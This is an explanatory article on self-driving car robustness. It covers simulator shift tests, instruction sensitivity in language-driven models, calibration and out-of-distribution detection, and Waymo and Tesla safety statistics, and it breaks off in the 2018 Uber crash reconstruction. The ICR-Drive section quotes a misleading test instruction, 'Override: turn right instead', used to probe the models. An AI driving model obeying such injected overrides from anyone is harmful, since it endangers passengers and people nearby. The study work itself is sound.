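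Training with RoG-DAgger reduced the problem, even though the training didn't include these situations. Success on the changed routes rose from 55% for the published SimLingo to 66%, while success on the familiar routes stayed at about 80%. The retrained model often slowed and stopped at a blocked road. Zhong and colleagues suggest that it had learned a more general response from its own near-collisions, though they did not test this explanation directly.

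### Changed instructions

Some driving models also follow instructions in words, and these can differ from the training data too. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, tested two such models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in CARLA. They kept each route, its traffic and its weather the same and changed only the instructions. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" might become "Just up ahead, take a left" (reworded), "Make a turn up ahead" (vague), or "Override: turn right instead" (misleading). Other versions contained typing errors or unusual capitals. The table shows the average driving scores:

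| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full routes | BEVDriver, full routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| With errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

The rewording and typing errors are the fairest tests, since a human driver would still know what to do. They lowered the score in six of eight comparisons, but raised it for LMDrive on the full routes. The typing errors in Hamid and colleagues' own variations raised that score by 9.4 points, but when they had GPT-4o write the variations instead, the typing errors lowered it by 5.0. LMDrive is clearly sensitive to wording, but the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain.

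The vague instructions often leave out which way to turn, so a wrong turn is not necessarily the model's fault. The misleading instructions raise the question of whose instructions the car should obey. A car that turns right when told to "override" the route is following its latest instruction, but this would be dangerous if anyone could give such an instruction.

Fewer traffic violations did not always mean better driving in these tests. With reworded instructions on the full routes, BEVDriver's score for avoiding violations improved from 0.820 to 0.957, but it completed an average of 45% of each route, down from 60%, so it had fewer chances to break the rules.

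The reasoning a model writes can also affect its driving. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo on Bench2Drive with and without its written reasoning. The reasoning improved results on 14.5% of routes, worsened them on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write anything before choosing a path, which raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2%. The tests used familiar kinds of situations, so the study does not show whether written reasoning helps more when something unexpected happens.

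### How far the simulator results apply

The 22.8% fall depends on which changes the benchmark's designers chose. More walls and fewer roadside distractions would have made it larger, so it isn't an estimate for cars on real roads. CARLA's graphics are only partly realistic, and its standard situations use few objects, which makes it easier for a model to learn that a cone means "change lanes". A company with recordings from many cities has far more varied examples, but it can't record every kind of obstacle.

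Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that robustness in CARLA is not sufficient for real roads, but argue that it is a necessary first step. This is reasonable for models trained in CARLA, but a model trained on real video might fail in the simulator simply because the graphics look unfamiliar, and still drive well on real roads. A model might also do well in the simulator and fail on a real street, since a simulator may leave out the sensor noise and unpredictable human behaviour that cause trouble there. Testing the same change in both settings, such as an unfamiliar obstacle on a closed track and a copy of it in the simulator, would show how well simulated failures predict real ones.

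## Can a driving model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A driving model can give useful warnings of some mistakes, but no known method catches them all. When dangerous surprises are rare, most warnings are false alarms. A warning can come from the model's probabilities or from out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether the input resembles the training data.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct:

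P(correct | confidence = p) = p

For a classifier, confidence usually means the highest probability in its softmax output. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sorted predictions into groups by confidence and averaged the gaps:

ECE = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

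Suppose a pedestrian detector makes 1,000 predictions:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.05. In the last group, the detector makes 50 mistakes, but its stated confidence implies only 10. A detector can also have a low ECE without being useful. If 2% of pictures contain a pedestrian, a model that always answers "no pedestrian" with 98% confidence has an ECE of zero.

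Guo and colleagues found that a network with 110 layers was much more confident than its accuracy justified, while an older five-layer design was well calibrated. One reason is that after a large network has learned to classify nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number before the softmax. If two categories have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98. Dividing by 2 reduces this to 0.88 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Engineers choose the number using labelled examples kept out of training.

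Some newer image models are underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, which was 86.2% accurate on ImageNet, was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling cut this to 0.016. But a distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the initial underconfidence had partly offset that rise. At the highest severity of image corruption, temperature scaling increased the ECE of another new model, EVA, by 0.034. Calibrating a driving model on clear days may therefore make its probabilities less reliable in a storm.

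Older networks in the same tests were already overconfident and became extremely so under shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that models such as CLIP give nearly uniform probabilities unless these are rescaled. A confidence of 0.4 can therefore mean quite different things in different models.

### Noisy input and missing experience

A model can be uncertain because its input is noisy. A shape in fog might be a pedestrian or a post, and the picture may not contain enough information to decide, however many foggy pictures the model trained on. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and in this example radar might help. A model can also be uncertain about a clear picture, such as one of an overturned horsebox, if its training data contained nothing similar. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training examples would reduce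 it.

Disagreement among several models, called an ensemble, can help to separate the two. Engineers train copies of a network from different random starting weights, run them all on the same picture and average their probabilities. They can measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two. The entropy of the averaged probabilities then splits into two parts:

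total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement

| Picture | Probability of a pedestrian, models 1 and 2 | Total | Individual average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in fog | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar vehicle | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averaged probability is 0.5 for both pictures, but only the second produces disagreement. However, models that share training data can make the same mistakes. All four of the best learned models in Fail2Drive failed when a wall carried a photograph of a road, so comparing their plans might not have revealed the error. An ensemble of five full networks also needs about five times the computation of one.

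### Output confidence and distance

The detector that needs the least computation raises an alarm when the highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. But softmax divides all the probability among the known categories, based only on the differences between their scores. Suppose the scores for pedestrian, car and cone are 11, 15 and 10 for one picture, and −9, −5 and −10 for another. Both pictures get a probability of 0.98 for "car", although no category fits the second one well.

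Distance-based detectors measure how far an input's representation lies from those of the training data. PixOOD, a leading detector for road scenes, does this for each patch of a picture. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe the steps:

1. A frozen DINOv2 encoder turns each patch of 14 × 14 pixels into a vector.
2. For each of 19 categories, such as road or car, a small network scores how well the patch fits. The program also measures the distance from the patch to the nearest of 1,000 typical vectors for that category.
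3. The program compares these two numbers with those of familiar patches in the category, and converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. A high value means that the patch resembles the category.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest of the 19 values.

If a patch best matches "road", with a value of 0.03, its anomaly score is 0.97. The 19 categories come from labelled street scenes, so the detector as a whole depends on labels.

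Distance can reveal only the differences that the encoder keeps. If a wall with a photograph of a road on it gets nearly the same vectors as a real road, the wall will look familiar. The encoder's training data therefore matters. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) attributes DINOv2's advantage at this task mainly to its training images rather than its size, and reports that combining several encoders did not beat the best single one.

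### When unfamiliar pictures seem more likely

A generative model that learns how probable each picture is can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones, so a low probability is not a reliable test for unfamiliar pictures. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely picture. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 for house numbers. Two other types of generative model also rated the house numbers as more likely. The effect did not occur when Glow was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

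Part of the explanation is that the most likely point may not resemble a typical one. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in one of these pictures, and a variance of 1 in each, nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. But the density at the centre is about e^1,536 times as high as at a typical sample. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that, in a simplified version of Glow, pictures with less variation than the training data can get higher likelihoods for a similar reason. A detector based on likelihood could therefore rate a plain white trailer across the road as more normal than a busy street.

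### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 95%, an engineer first runs the trained model on, say, 999 new labelled pictures. Each picture gets an error score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The engineer sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If that score is 0.7, the set for each later picture includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A shape with probabilities of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.10 for post gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the planner should allow for both.

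The guarantee is

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 0.95

The guarantee holds for any model, although a poor one gives large sets. The proof requires the 999 pictures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new picture's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time.

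Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 999 pictures show dry streets and 20% of snowy pictures have error scores above 0.7, the sets contain the right answer for only 80% of snowy pictures. Neighbouring video frames also break the assumption, because they are not exchangeable with frames from other drives. The guarantee is also only an average over all pictures. If 90% of objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, a method that covers 98% of cars and 68% of pedestrians still reaches 95% overall.

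### What self-supervised representations can detect

In some self-supervised encoders, a short representation is a warning that the picture is unfamiliar. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) found that representations from SimCLR and a related method became shorter as pictures differed more from the training data. Das and Chaudhari use the same signal in PolarReg. Its lengths should follow a known distribution, so an engineer can choose in advance the length below which a picture is rejected. Rejecting the lowest 5% of that distribution should exclude about 5% of familiar pictures.

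Researchers trained an encoder on ImageNet and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar picture is scored as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures averaged over 8 × 8 blocks | 0.99 |
| Retina images | 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.82 |
| Galaxies | 0.80 |
| ImageNet pictures with strong blur | 0.76 |
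| ImageNet pictures with mild blur or half the contrast | 0.50 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is modest for detecting galaxies, which look nothing like most ImageNet photographs. An unfamiliar vehicle on an ordinary street is probably harder to detect.

The length of a representation also works as a confidence score. A linear probe classified 76.7% of all ImageNet test pictures correctly, but 91.8% of the tenth with the longest representations. However, a short representation can mean either that the object is partly hidden or that it was missing from the encoder's training data, so the score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

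### Unknown obstacles in road scenes

LostAndFound, a widely used test, contains 1,203 frames with small obstacles on the road. Researchers report two numbers. Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to obstacles, averaged over different thresholds. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. The standard test counts only pixels on the road and pavement. de Martino and colleagues also scored the whole frame:

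| PixOOD's encoder | AP, road region | FPR95, road region | AP, whole frame | FPR95, whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.46% | 1.81% | 0.20% | 70.49% |
| DINOv3 | 78.86% | 14.61% | 0.31% | 62.11% |

They attribute the collapse to false alarms away from the road, among buildings, plants and sky. A car could ignore those areas, but it would need another model to find the road, and it might then miss an animal about to run out from the verge. Even 1.81% amounts to about 9,500 falsely flagged pixels per frame if the road region fills a quarter of the frame.

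The detector can run fast enough for a car, at 75 frames per second on a small onboard computer, but only with pictures 640 pixels wide. The scores in the table come from pictures 2,048 pixels wide. On a railway test with artificial obstacles, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered the AP from 43.62% to 39.51% with DINOv2, and from 56.75% to 10.60% with DINOv3.

*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines CLIP with a filter based on position. Its method reached an AP of 75.01% on Fishyscapes' version of LostAndFound, the highest in its comparison. On the more conspicuous objects in the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, it had an FPR95 of 2.89%.

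All of these tests could miss a planning mistake in a scene made of familiar parts. For example, PlanT 2.0 failed at roadworks marked only by a warning sign, and a detector trained on many such signs would probably not have flagged the scene.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

A detector must recognise unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when more training data would bring such a detector close to the best possible error rate, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that no training method can guarantee this in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap.

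Suppose a plain white shape appears in 10% of familiar scenes and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and other evidence separates the rest perfectly. If a share α of all scenes is unfamiliar, the error rate is

0.5 × α if the detector treats the shape as familiar

0.1 × (1 − α) if it treats the shape as unfamiliar

The first choice is better when α is below one-sixth, and the second when it is above. The familiar training data contains no information about α, so adding more of it cannot determine which choice is better.

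Fang and colleagues showed that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but they also found realistic conditions in which it is learnable, such as when the images clearly differ in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, give a more hopeful result for cases where a known minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data grows. Nobody knows of such a distance for street scenes, where a pedestrian in an unusual costume may look much like an ordinary one.

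### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 5% of familiar ones. In a million scenes:

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 1 in 527. If each scene lasts 10 seconds, the car gets an alarm every 200 seconds on average, but a real one only about every 29 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. The AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar scenes are.

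Video can help because, as *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) points out, a real obstacle in one frame is likely to appear in the next ones too. If the car waited for two alarms in a row, and the detector's errors were independent between frames, about 1 alarm in 29 would be real, although the detector would catch only 90% of unfamiliar scenes. In practice, an odd shadow can also last for many frames, so the improvement would be smaller.

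### What the car should do on an alarm

Braking hard at every alarm could cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose hard braking prevents a crash in one out of ten real alarms. With 1 real alarm in 527, it prevents one crash per 5,270 alarms. If more than 1 hard stop in 5,270 causes an equally serious rear-end crash, ignoring the detector would be safer.

A gentler first response does less harm when the alarm is false. The car could slow slightly and leave a larger gap while it checks the same spot with lidar or radar. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network's confidence is low. The car could save hard braking for an obstacle that persists, lies in its path and is too close for a gentler response.

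A Level 2 system can also alert its driver, but a driver who gets a false alarm every few minutes may learn to ignore the alerts. A Level 4 car cannot rely on a driver, though it may have separate checking software or remote staff to consult. Stopping can be unsafe, for instance in a tunnel or on a level crossing. Braking can also be the wrong manoeuvre, as in some of Zhong and colleagues' simulated near-crashes, where the car needed to swerve.

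## How safe are driverless cars on public roads, and how sure can anyone be?

Strong evidence shows that Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo has not yet driven far enough to show the same for deaths, which are rarer and so take more miles to measure. Tesla's driverless cars have covered only about a hundredth as many miles as Waymo's.

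### How many miles it takes

If crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. At a rate of r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−rn)

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/n deaths per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a rate of r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After 30 million miles without a death, for example, the true rate could still be as high as one death per 10 million miles.

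In their 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their starting point, a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death just to show that they are no worse than people.

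Every death raises the requirement. The table applies the same 95% test to fleets that have had some:

| Deaths so far | Highest expected number consistent with the record | Miles needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Showing that a car is somewhat better than people takes much longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause 54.5 deaths at RAND's rate, and a fleet 20% safer would cause 43.6. A Poisson count of about 44 typically varies by its square root, 6.6, so the gap of 10.9 is only just large enough for 95% confidence. Young (2020) notes in *Automated Driving System Safety* that the required distance is billions of miles in models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before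 release.

Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people and those deaths are not independent. Counting crashes raises the required distance only slightly, to 291 million miles.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by late August, none of them considered Waymo's fault. The third appears to be the death of a pedestrian in Dallas, described in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. That death happened after June and outside those five areas, which leaves two fatal crashes in the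 271.3 million miles.

The two events amount to a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.22, so the true rate could be from 0.09 to 2.66 per 100 million miles. This record is therefore consistent with a fleet twelve times as safe as RAND's human average or one more than twice as dangerous.

If only crashes that were Waymo's fault were counted, the total would be zero, and the rule of three would put the upper limit at 1.10, almost exactly the human rate. But that comparison would favour Waymo, because the human rate includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers did nothing wrong. The human rate, which comes from RAND, also covers rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths, whereas the Waymo figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a significant result on deaths, and it publishes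 no separate figure for them.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if their software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but the reconstructions don't cover crashes caused by errors that only software would make.

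### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are common enough to measure. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided in Waymo's release. The intervals come from applying the Poisson calculation to Waymo's crashes, and they assume the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
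|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. The comparison group is everyone driving on those roads, including drunk and distracted drivers.

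Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2025 paper, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises the paper's results as 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians, 82% fewer with injured cyclists and 82% fewer with injured motorcyclists. The figures have barely changed since, although the distance covered has grown almost fivefold.

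The crash counts are based on reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires, and Waymo publishes the reports' identifiers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. The mileage comes from Waymo alone, because NHTSA does not collect it.

### Is the human comparison fair?

Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The uncorrected comparison is biased against Waymo, because Waymo has to report every alleged injury. Waymo does not make this correction to the human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

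**Choice of roads.** The human injury rate is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies much less by city, between 0.52 and 0.86, so the reduction in each city depends heavily on the human rate. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 is still 66% below the rate in Phoenix, the lowest human rate of the five cities. Human crash rates tend to be higher late at night, but the weighting by location does not account for the time of day because the official mileage is an annual average.

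Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile would make Waymo look worse than it is. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A company's records count its own vehicles, so the human figure has to count vehicles too, as it does in Waymo's comparison. In 2022 the national rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

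Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it. If it can't obtain the report in time, it marks the severity as unknown and leaves the crash out of the serious category. That category contains only three crashes, so three missing ones would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

### Fault, empty cars and crashes without contact

Waymo's figures include every crash in which its car was hit, whoever was to blame. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving Waymo. The reviewers had no stake in Waymo, but they relied on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes.

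The release shows a similar pattern. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up 88 of its 183 injury crashes. The driver behind is usually at fault, but a car that stops unexpectedly can make such a crash more likely. Understanding AI found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, the cars were almost always being too cautious.

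The comparison misses some harm of this kind because Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, since police records do not count untouched vehicles either. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV driving round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so a crash like this would not count even on a city street. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it excludes more harm from driverless cars if they stop in awkward places more often than people do.

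*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports several objections from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, along with Waymo's replies. One objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy with or without passengers. The data support Waymo here, since the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes. Nor does the lack of passengers make a pedestrian less likely to be hurt.

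The group also points out that all the miles Waymo has ever driven are a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion that Americans drive in a year. Waymo replies that the uncertainty depends mainly on its own crash count and hardly at all on how far everyone else drives. Waymo is right about injuries, as the narrow intervals show, but the group's doubt about deaths is justified because two crashes are too few to be sure.

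### New software and new cities

Waymo's crash figures combine results from all the software versions it has used without a driver. Fortune (2026) reported reductions of 80% in injury crashes and 91% in serious ones after 127 million miles. After 271.3 million miles, the reductions were 82% and 95%, so the recent software has probably been at least as safe on average as the older versions.

A single bad release would be hard to detect. Suppose a new version doubled the injury rate and drove 5 million miles before Waymo replaced it, causing about 6.7 injury crashes instead of 3.4. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

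Results for a new city can also look more certain than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. If its cars had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers, its 67 million miles in Los Angeles would have produced about 10, with about a 0.004% chance of none. Its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta would have produced only 1.9, with a 15% chance of none.

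None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record provides little evidence about winter driving in Denver, where Waymo plans to open this year. It also provides little evidence about freeway driving. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that California has since barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer a partly separate check, because they come from people seeking compensation, whether or not the police are involved. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led a study of third-party claims (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, *Heliyon*, 2024). According to Waymo, its cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims in 3.8 million miles. By the rule of three, having no injury claims over that distance is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.79 per million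 miles.

A second Swiss Re study, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, covered 25 million miles:

| Waymo compared with | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer bodily-injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured human drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of cars from model years 2018–2021 | 86% | 90% |

The second row matters because part of Waymo's advantage might have come from using modern cars. Newer cars did have fewer claims, but this explains very little of the gap. Claims also help show who was at fault, since a third party normally claims against the driver it holds responsible.

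The studies are not fully independent of Waymo. Gode, Chen and Victor, three of the six people who wrote the first study, also co-wrote Waymo's 2024 crash paper. But Swiss Re's data on human drivers are a different source from police records, and the two methods produce similar results.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla published a safety report for its driverless cars in October 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) states that the report covers 3.11 million miles driven with no Tesla employee on board, in six cities in Texas and Florida, from 22 January to 18 October. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) adds that the report leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where the cars still have safety drivers.

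By its own count, Tesla had no crashes in the three categories below. It also estimated how many human drivers would have had over the same distance, which makes it possible to calculate the chance that they would have had none either:

| Category | Tesla | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with injuries | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Crashes with airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
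| Pedestrians or cyclists struck | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is therefore almost no evidence. The zero for injuries would be strong evidence if Tesla counted injuries as Waymo does, but Tesla counts only those from crashes in which the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded crash, which Tesla gives as an example, another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital.

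Waymo's rules would count that crash, giving Tesla at least one injury crash in 3.11 million miles, or 0.32 per million, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.79. Waymo's rate of 0.67 lies well inside this range, so Tesla's cars could be safer than Waymo's or considerably more dangerous. If Tesla's rule were applied to Waymo, so that a crash counted only when the robotaxi did the hitting, at least 72 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed would not count.

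Tesla has since claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised driving.

### What the regulator's crash data can and cannot show

NHTSA publishes the crash reports that companies file, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against comparing companies by their totals. Companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. An initial report may also be incomplete or unverified, and one crash can appear more than once.

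Journalists have estimated Tesla's crash rate by dividing its reported crashes by mileage from other sources. Electrek calculated one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla, based on four crashes in the first 250,000 miles, and one per 98,600 miles for Waymo. With only four crashes, Tesla's true rate could be from one per 24,000 miles to one per 229,000. By February 2026 the total had reached 14, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Over the 800,000 miles that Fortune estimated, this is one crash per 57,000 miles, and the true rate could be from one per 34,000 to one per 105,000. That range includes Waymo's rate, so even 14 crashes do not clearly show a difference between the two companies.

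The two totals were also collected under different rules. In June 2025, the month Tesla's service began, NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes. Waymo's total includes years in which any damage counted, which inflates it relative to Tesla's. Many of these crashes are trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* puts the median speed in 43 Tesla robotaxi reports at about 1 mile per hour.

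Safety monitors make it impossible to calculate a like-for-like crash rate. Tesla began its service with a person on board who could stop the car, and Electrek notes that there are no data on how often these monitors prevented a crash. If they prevented half of the crashes that the software would otherwise have had, there would have been 28 crashes without them instead of the 14 reported, and if they prevented nine out of ten, there would have been 140. Nobody can choose between these figures unless Tesla publishes the monitors' interventions and separate mileage for driving with and without monitors.

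Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its permitted conditions. Fortune reported in February that Tesla was withholding its narratives as confidential business information. Understanding AI used Waymo's narratives to work out who hit whom and whether the robotaxi had done something odd beforehand. Outsiders cannot do this for Tesla without its narratives.

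Some reports have also arrived late. Tesla reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, and NHTSA (2025) opened an audit. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Faults that a good average can hide

A software fault that caused one serious injury every 100 million miles would raise Waymo's serious-crash rate from 0.011 to 0.021 per million miles, still 90% below the human rate. Every car with that software would repeat the mistake in the same situation, and the injuries could fall mainly on one group, such as children near schools.

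Other faults do not affect the crash rate because they have not hurt anyone yet. bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* mentions about 20 reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses in Austin, and TecnoAndroid says that NHTSA is examining reports of Tesla robotaxis speeding near schools, none of which involved a collision. A mile that includes an illegal pass still counts as safe if no one is injured, so investigators have to find such faults by examining what the cars did in individual incidents.

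## What have investigations of failures found?

The best-documented failures of self-driving cars had several causes, usually a software mistake and a human one. Distribution shift may have contributed to some of them, but no investigation described here established that it did.

Two federal agencies investigate most of these cases in the United States. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can order a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. Both publish early accounts that they may later revise.

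### The Uber test car in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
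| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
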